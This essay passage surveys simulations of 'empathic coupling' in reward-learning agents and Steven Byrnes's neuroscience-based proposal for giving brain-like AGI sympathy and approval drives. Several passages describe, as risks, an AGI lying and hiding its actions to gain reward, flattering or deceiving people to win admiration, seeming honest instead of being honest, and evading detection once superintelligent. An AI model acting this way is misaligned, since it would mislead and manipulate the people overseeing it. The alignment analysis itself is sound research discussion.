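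In one test, two agents needed the same food, only one could eat at a time, and each scored points when it let the other eat. GPT-4o-mini did far better at sharing than the learning agents. Because sharing itself earned points, the test shows little about whether an agent concerned only with its own needs would share.

### Agents that share another's need

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested simulated agents without such a bonus. Man and Damasio had earlier argued for building machines that can be harmed, and these agents could starve.

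In the simplest of the three worlds, modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys, an agent called the Possessor has food and another, called the Partner, has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

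Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, all learning from homeostatic reward. One sensed only its own energy, and another could also observe the Partner's. The third could not observe the Partner, but half of the Partner's distance from its set point counted as part of its own:

D = D of the Possessor + 0.5 × D of the Partner

The fourth version could observe the Partner and also had this coupling. In this world, D is about 0.05 for an agent with high energy and 3.00 for one with low energy. Feeding a hungry Partner therefore reduces a coupled Possessor's D by about 1.47, as long as the Possessor's own energy stays high. An uncoupled Possessor gets no reward for feeding the Partner.

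Over 20 training runs of each version, only the coupled Possessors kept both agents alive for long. A coupled Possessor that could not observe the Partner passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. One that could observe the Partner learned to pass food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

The same difference appeared in the two larger worlds. In one, both agents moved freely on a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it. Accidents could also disable an agent at any time. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to help, even though each might later need the other.

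In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression" of five numbers, calculated from its energy with a fixed formula. The Possessor knew its own energy and expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then applied this to the Partner's expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in a world where the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor.

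| What the Possessor had | With training in reading expressions | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling | 2147 | 1628 |
| Both | 2625 | 1125 |

Training helped the coupled agents, though their results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man did not expect coupled agents to do so well without training and have no firm explanation for it. The method also relies on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way, so a robot could not learn to read a human face by studying its own unless its designers had made the two faces work alike.

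One objection is that Yoshida and Man built the result into the reward. They show that in the simplest world, an agent rewarded only for regulating its own energy always does best by eating, even if it can see that the Partner is hungry. The coupled agent helps because it is also rewarded for reducing the Partner's hunger.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, accepts this for a smaller system, in which information about the partner can affect the agent's choice only through coupling. The agent does not learn. It uses fixed rules to predict its own future state and picks the action with the best predicted result, so one can calculate exactly when it starts to help.

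In a one-step version, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent gives its food to the partner only if it weights the partner's shortage at least about 91 per cent as heavily as its own. Helping leaves the agent at 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner at 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task, the agent fetches food from one end of a corridor and carries it to a partner at the other. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or replaced the partner's true energy level with a wrong one.

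In the corridor, a weight of 25 per cent was enough for the agent to help when moving and staying alive used little energy. When they used more, the agent did not help even at full weight. No single weight therefore makes an agent helpful in all conditions. Sanyal does not claim that the agent feels empathy.

### Needing people and caring how they fare

Kismet's social drive made it need people but took no account of their welfare. Suppose a robot has a company gap of 300 and its caregiver has a rest gap of 500. If she stays up to play, the robot's gap falls to 0 and hers rises to 1200. If the robot is rewarded only for reducing its own gap, it gains 300 by keeping her awake. If half of her gap also counts as its own, it gains 300 but loses 350, so it does better to let her sleep. If only 40 per cent of her gap counted, it would lose 280 and would still keep her up.

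A robot that only needs people has a reason to keep them alive and nearby, but a prisoner would satisfy its social drive as well as a willing guest would. An agent can also help others without needing company. The agents that Yoshida and Man built had no social drive, yet the coupled ones fed their partners.

In *Empathy*, the psychologists Zaki and Ochsner (2016) similarly divide empathy into sharing another person's state, understanding it and being motivated to help. People who share and understand someone's distress often want to help, but they can also respond by looking away. The simulated agents could not look away, because the coupling was always on. If a person's distress affected a robot only when it saw her face, the robot could reduce its own D by leaving the room.

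Coupling also has the plush cow problem. If the robot judges a person's welfare by her expression, it can earn reward by making her smile, whether or not she is better off. Someone must also decide which of her needs count and where their set points lie. Yoshida and Man's agents only had to track a single number for energy, and they knew its correct level in advance. A person may want to stay up late, skip a meal or be left alone with her grief, and a robot that treated each of these as a deviation to correct would interfere with her while reducing its own D.

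## What would a brain-like AGI need from its social instincts?

Yoshida and Man could reward an agent for feeding its partner because their program contained a number for the partner's energy. A human brain has no direct reading of anyone else's hunger or distress, so it has to work out how another person feels from a face, a voice or a text message, and something must then make that conclusion matter. Steven Byrnes has been trying since 2019 to explain how brains do this, because he thinks designers could put a modified version of the mechanism into a brain-like AGI.

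### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account, it starts life with learning algorithms but no knowledge. A newborn's cortex has no concept of a dog, a debt or a friend, and builds these from patterns in what the child senses. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify in detail and supplies the innate drives, which make some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant.

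Hunger shows how the hypothalamus and the cortex work together. Byrnes points to a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal is undernourished. They produce the feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The cortex, not these neurons, learns about supermarkets, and the reward for eating makes them worth visiting.

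A brain-like AGI would have the same division. It would learn a model of the world and use it to plan, and its programmers would write a reward function in place of the innate drives. In his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important way to influence what such an AGI wants. He assumes that, without a good solution, it would pursue its reward with no concern for people, and would lie and hide what it had done when that helped.

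### Two ways to give an AGI good motives

Byrnes sees two broad paths. In the first, *controlled AGI*, designers try to build an AGI with a particular goal they have chosen, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. In the second, *social-instinct AGI*, they find out which innate drives lead people to behave kindly, edit those drives and install them in the AGI. Its goals then develop through experience, so the designers would not know them in advance. Their confidence would have to come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

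The second path has the advantage of a natural example, which controlled AGI lacks. Some people care about others, so some combination of drives and experience must produce caring. Byrnes used to recommend working on both paths, partly because designers could combine them. He has since become much more pessimistic about controlled AGI.

Byrnes has serious doubts about social-instinct AGI too. It would not grow up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, and neuroscientists may work out only some of the relevant circuits. Designers therefore could not simply argue that the AGI would behave well because people with the same drives do. They would need to know how particular drives combine with particular experiences to form moral intuitions. Byrnes says this would take a whole textbook that nobody has written.

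Raising the AGI in a loving family would not remove the need for social instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly at home from birth, and some of these experiments have ended in terrible injuries. Affection can help make a child kind because the child already has drives that respond to it.

### How could an innate circuit react to a friend's bad news?

Suppose Maya gets a text from her friend Tom, who has lost his job, and she feels sorry for him. If sympathy depends on an innate drive, some circuit in her Steering Subsystem has to react to this news. But her knowledge of Tom, jobs and text messages is in her cortex, as learned patterns. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares such knowledge to a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". An innate circuit therefore can't find the relevant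 entries by looking up a label such as "friend" or "misfortune".

Maya's genes cannot supply the connection, because they were fixed long before she met Tom and before her cortex had formed a pattern for him. Learning alone cannot supply it either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it is right. To learn that Tom's news calls for sympathy, Maya's brain would need a signal marking the occasions that call for sympathy, and the puzzle is where that signal comes from.

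This is the *symbol grounding problem* as Byrnes uses the term, the question of how a fixed innate circuit can respond to a concept that the rest of the brain has learned but not labelled. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he concedes that the problem might have no solution, in which case his division of the brain would be wrong. He thinks it has one, though his proposal has changed a good deal over the years. The version described here follows his May 2026 revision.

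### From a face detector to another person's feelings

The proposal starts with crude innate detectors. For example, a circuit in the brainstem reacts to small things that skitter, including harmless centipedes, but misses dangerous spiders that keep still. Byrnes argues that practically all animals also have detectors for their own species. In humans, these would respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. When one fires, it triggers what he calls the *social attention reflex*, which turns a person's eyes and thoughts towards whoever set it off.

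A detector of this kind can train a better one. Byrnes gives the example of goslings, which will follow almost any suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, including a boot. In his sketch, a crude detector fires when something roughly mother-like is in view, which trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and the gosling is left with a detector for one particular goose or boot, which has a fixed connection to the innate circuits. Byrnes offers this as a plausible exercise and says he has not read the research on imprinting closely.

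Maya's brain could do something similar with people. Each time a face or voice triggers her social attention reflex, a learned predictor learns to associate the reflex with whatever else she was thinking about. It gradually starts to respond to names, memories and messages as well, so thinking about Tom can trigger the reflex even when he isn't nearby.

Another predictor learns about Maya's own feelings. Her Steering Subsystem has a signal for her bodily state, and this signal serves as the correct answer while the predictor learns which pattern in her cortex goes with distress. Byrnes compares this to a *linear probe*, a simple program that AI researchers train to find a known property in the internal activity of a neural network. The predictor learns only while Maya is paying attention to her own body. If it also learned while she was reading about a furious character in a novel, it would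 connect the concept of fury with her own bodily state at the time, perhaps mild annoyance.

All of this comes together when Tom's message arrives:

1. Thinking about Tom triggers the social attention reflex.
2. For a fraction of a second, the reflex draws Maya's attention away from how she feels herself.
3. The patterns for feelings no longer have to match her own state, so they settle on whatever best fits her thoughts about Tom, which is distress.
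4. The predictor that learned from Maya's own distress recognises the pattern and sends a signal.
5. Because the reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as information about someone else.

Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It gives an innate circuit the information that another person is distressed, even though the circuit has no concept of jobs or messages. The predictor does not learn during the simulation, so it cannot learn to ignore Tom's distress because Maya herself is fine.

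The simulation is much more limited than what people normally mean by empathy, which can last for minutes and often takes effort. It also carries only feelings. If Maya imagines Tom looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem cannot use that information, because it has no representation of saxophones.

The circuit also needs a way to tell that Tom is a friend. Byrnes proposes an innate signal that places people on a scale from friend to enemy. If good things tend to happen when Maya is with Tom, or thinking about him, the signal moves towards friend. Someone who feeds her when she is hungry can become a friend in this sense without any innate definition of friendship. Another signal, bodily arousal, reflects how much seems to be at stake with the person. This is why a boss's bad mood can affect Maya more than a neighbour's, even if she is on good terms with both.

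Byrnes describes the circuit in diagrams, without an equation, but a simple version would be

reward = F × I × P

where F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, I is how important the interaction feels, from 0 to 1, and P is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. With invented numbers, suppose that Tom's distress makes P = −0.6 and that I = 0.5. If Tom is a friend with F = 0.8, Maya's reward is −0.24. Thinking about his trouble is unpleasant, and a plan that would cheer him up becomes attractive. If he is a rival with F = −0.8, the same news gives her a reward of 0.24, and she enjoys it.

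### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes splits this circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings while thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy reward*: you want them to be happy | *Approval reward*: you want them to like and admire you |
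| Enemy | *Schadenfreude reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation reward*: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes uses timing to explain how one circuit could produce both compassion and a wish for admiration. A person's social attention reflex fires strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and the other person is usually thinking about them at that moment. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says that approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Tom looks pleased when he greets Maya, he is probably pleased with her, so she learns to seek whatever makes him feel that way about her.

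The effect then spreads to absent or imaginary people, so someone can care what a cartoon character would think of them. Byrnes traces pride, status-seeking and much of people's respect for social norms to approval reward. He explains guilt similarly, observing that he feels it most sharply when he pictures a friend's disappointment.

The theory also offers a reason why kindness and a desire for admiration don't always go together. Someone who hardly reacts to a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would get most of their training when others were thinking about them, and so would come to care more about being liked than about how other people were doing.

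Byrnes would put sympathy and approval into an AGI and leave out schadenfreude and provocation. He does not think sympathy alone would be safe, because a powerful AGI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval reward should work against this, because it can lead to pride in respecting what people want. But an AGI that wanted only admiration would also be dangerous, since it could flatter people, deceive them and eventually alter their brains to make them adore it. The robot that learned to look terrified to fetch its caregiver would have been doing something similar on a very small scale.

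Much therefore depends on what the AGI becomes proud of. Suppose it seeks the approval of one person, Hugh. Hugh approves when the AGI is honest, but also when it only seems honest, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn. Byrnes would rather start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. An AGI with these drives would come to admire people who share them, and approval reward would make it proud of being like them. Byrnes hopes this would produce a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, even if they disliked the answer.

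He admits that he is describing a version of himself, and says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of looks worse. The plan relies on one of the least developed parts of his theory. He is still unsure how delight in understanding turns into pride in sharing the truth, though he suspects some kind of cross-talk between thoughts.

### What Kismet had and what it lacked

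The symbol grounding problem did not arise in Kismet because Breazeal and her colleagues designed both ends of every connection. The face detector's output went to the social drive through a weight they had set, so the drive did not depend on a learned concept of a person. This made the robot possible to build in the 1990s, but it also meant that nothing Kismet might have learned could affect its drives. If a visitor had told Kismet that Breazeal was ill, the robot could have reacted only to the visitor's tone of voice.

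Byrnes considers three ways to give an AGI concepts of emotion that its reward function can read:

- The AGI could have human-like emotions itself and learn to recognise them, as Maya does.
- It could learn about emotions by watching a great deal of video, after which programmers would search its network for the right patterns and label them.
- Programmers could write the concepts by hand.

The last of these is closest to Kismet, and Byrnes suspects that it could not work for an AGI. It is easy to list emotions but hard to connect "sad" to the countless faces, messages and situations that suggest sadness, and an AGI would have to learn those connections. Kismet did not need learned connections because it responded to so few things. Byrnes leans towards searching the network for patterns instead.

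Some of Kismet's design does carry over. Its face template was about as crude as the innate detectors that Byrnes describes, and its mistake with the plush cow was the sort he expects such detectors to make. But Kismet had only the crude detector, whereas Byrnes thinks the brain uses it to train a better one. Kismet's classifier for tone of voice did learn from labelled examples, but people supplied the labels, which in Byrnes's theory come from an innate reaction.

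In both designs, the effect of a stimulus also depends on internal state. Kismet treated the same toy as desirable or undesirable depending on which drive the robot was trying to satisfy. Maya finds Tom's news painful or pleasant depending on whether he is a friend or a rival.

Byrnes suggests making it somewhat rewarding for an AGI to pay attention to people, because sympathy and approval can arise only while the AGI is thinking about someone. The social drive could provide that reward, but it would not determine whether the AGI cared about the people it sought out.

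Kismet had no counterpart to that kind of care. If a visitor had wept silently in front of the robot, with her face moving gently at a comfortable distance, its social drive would have come into range and it would have looked content. Kismet had fear and sorrow processes of its own, but it could not use them to recognise fear or sorrow in her.

Approval is a less obvious case because Kismet smiled when people praised it, but it would have smiled the same way if they had praised something else in the same tone. The robot also hung its head after a scolding, but it could not feel guilty, because nothing in its software connected the scolding with something it had done or with another person's disappointment.

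The agents that Yoshida and Man trained to read expressions came closer to Byrnes's proposal, because each applied what it had learned about itself to its partner. An AGI that learned about distress in this way could easily misjudge how people felt if its own distress had different causes from ours or went with different behaviour.

### How much of the theory has support?

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) is a preprint, and Byrnes becomes less confident in its claims as it goes on. He regards the crude detectors, the learned predictors and the two subsystems as rock-solid. He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and about transient empathetic simulation. He calls his specific examples of social instincts, including the circuit for compassion and spite, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

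The evidence is strongest for the general claim that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can produce social drives. Liu and colleagues studied one such group in mice, the isolation neurons, and Byrnes's best guess is that the social attention reflex depends on cells in the same part of the hypothalamus. But the isolation neurons respond to whether a mouse has company, so they are not evidence that any circuit responds to how another mouse feels.

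Experiments on helping are more relevant. Byrnes cites one study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and another in which rats freed a trapped companion only if they felt friendly towards it. These results fit the idea of a signal that rates others as friends or enemies. But Byrnes points out that they do not require empathetic simulation, because a happy rat might make a squeak that other rats find rewarding to hear. He could not find clear evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, so the spite half of the circuit has even less support from animal studies.

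Byrnes supports the complete circuit mostly with everyday experience, its fit with the rest of his model, and elimination, since he cannot think of another way to build most social instincts. Elimination is a weak argument when so few people have looked for alternatives in this form. He suggests that laboratory researchers could locate the brainstem's face detector, trace where its signals go, and study each destination in turn. He also expects a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain to be possible within years, which would show whether connections of the right kind exist.

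### How much is innate, and how much is culture?

Some readers think Byrnes attributes too much to innate circuits. A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* argues that a young child could learn a lot about other agents from scratch. People and animals move in ways that the simple physics of falling objects cannot predict, and this alone might be enough for a child to form the concept of an agent. Another critic argues that most social emotions develop through learning, starting from a smaller and simpler set of drives.

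Byrnes has no strong opinion about how complex the innate part is, and his later work has moved somewhat closer to his critics by deriving compassion, spite, pride and status-seeking from one circuit. But he insists that some social signal must be innate, because without one a child could become very good at predicting people and have no reason to care how they feel.

He argues that the wish for admiration is innate because children crave it very early, when it brings them no obvious benefit. He adds that adults would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. The observation about children is stronger evidence, though a small child may already have learned that admiration brings attention. The preference for Tom Hanks could easily come from a culture that celebrates film stars.

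A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval reward can sustain a norm but cannot start one. People disapprove of harmless things, such as unfashionable clothes, and somebody must have begun disapproving before anyone could win approval by joining in. Byrnes replied with a two-step model in which social patterns first arise from non-social causes and then influence what develops next. That is a reasonable answer, but it means approval reward does not determine which norms people end up with.

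Byrnes accepts that people who grow up in different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and he expects an AGI to need both suitable instincts and suitable experience to develop good motives. An AGI with approval reward might learn to take pride in being honest or ruthless, depending on the people around it. Designers could use software that recognises particular people to control whose approval is rewarding, but they could not easily choose which of those people's preferences the AGI would adopt.

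### Could designers leave out the spite?

Byrnes says designers need not copy every human social instinct. Copying them all could be risky, because they have contributed to feuds and massacres as well as to kindness. He believes the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, and that designers could remove schadenfreude and perhaps raise compassion above the human level. He expects this to have side effects, which may have workarounds, and says some other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

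In the simple equation above, designers could prevent F from falling below zero, so that the AGI would never get a reward for someone's suffering. But F could still be zero for strangers, in which case their suffering would have no effect on the AGI. An AGI that was indifferent to most of humanity could do enormous harm while pursuing other goals.

### Would an AGI count people as its own kind?

Humans have detectors for human faces and voices because their ancestors needed to recognise each other. An AGI has no such ancestors and no face, and it might have more in common with other AGIs than with people. Byrnes says its designers would choose the detectors. Machine-learning methods can already recognise human faces and speech, so designers could connect sympathy to these signals whether or not the AGI thought of humans as similar to itself. He would tune the detectors to people and leave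 out animals, trusting that people would want the AGI to treat animals well.

This deals with the starting point, but learning could still misdirect the AGI's sympathy. Byrnes worries that the AGI might come to regard people as most people regard bacteria, or that it might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed.

People also adjust their sympathy to suit themselves. Maya could stop answering Tom's messages because they upset her, and carers who work with traumatised people sometimes burn out and leave. Byrnes considers this a normal effect of sympathy reward, and an AGI with the same reward might do the same.

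Designers might try to correct such errors by continuing to supply labelled examples of who matters and how they feel. Byrnes argues that if the corrections continue indefinitely, new technology will eventually create cases in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If the corrections stop, the AGI will go on learning, and its earlier training may no longer fit its new understanding of the world. A gosling, by contrast, can safely stop learning what its mother looks like after 16 hours because she will look much the same next week. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable for an AGI and has not found a solution.

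### Would its kindness survive great power?

Byrnes himself also objects that people may behave well partly because they could be caught, while a superintelligent AGI could make plans that nobody would ever discover. If approval reward works only among people of roughly equal power, it would fail in a superintelligent AGI, where humans would need it most.

Byrnes answers by examining his own honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, even if the other person would hardly mind. Yet he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he cares more about seeing himself as an honest person than about his reputation. He thinks motives like this could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set things up in the right way. One person's introspection is weak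 evidence for that, particularly since Byrnes has never held such power.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AGI needs human-like motives at all. On this view, its motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the situations where it actually gets a chance to go rogue. Byrnes agrees that it would be surprising if imitating human biology were the best plan. He values the human example mainly because designers can use their knowledge of people to anticipate what might go wrong. That knowledge will help them less with an AGI far more powerful than any person has been.
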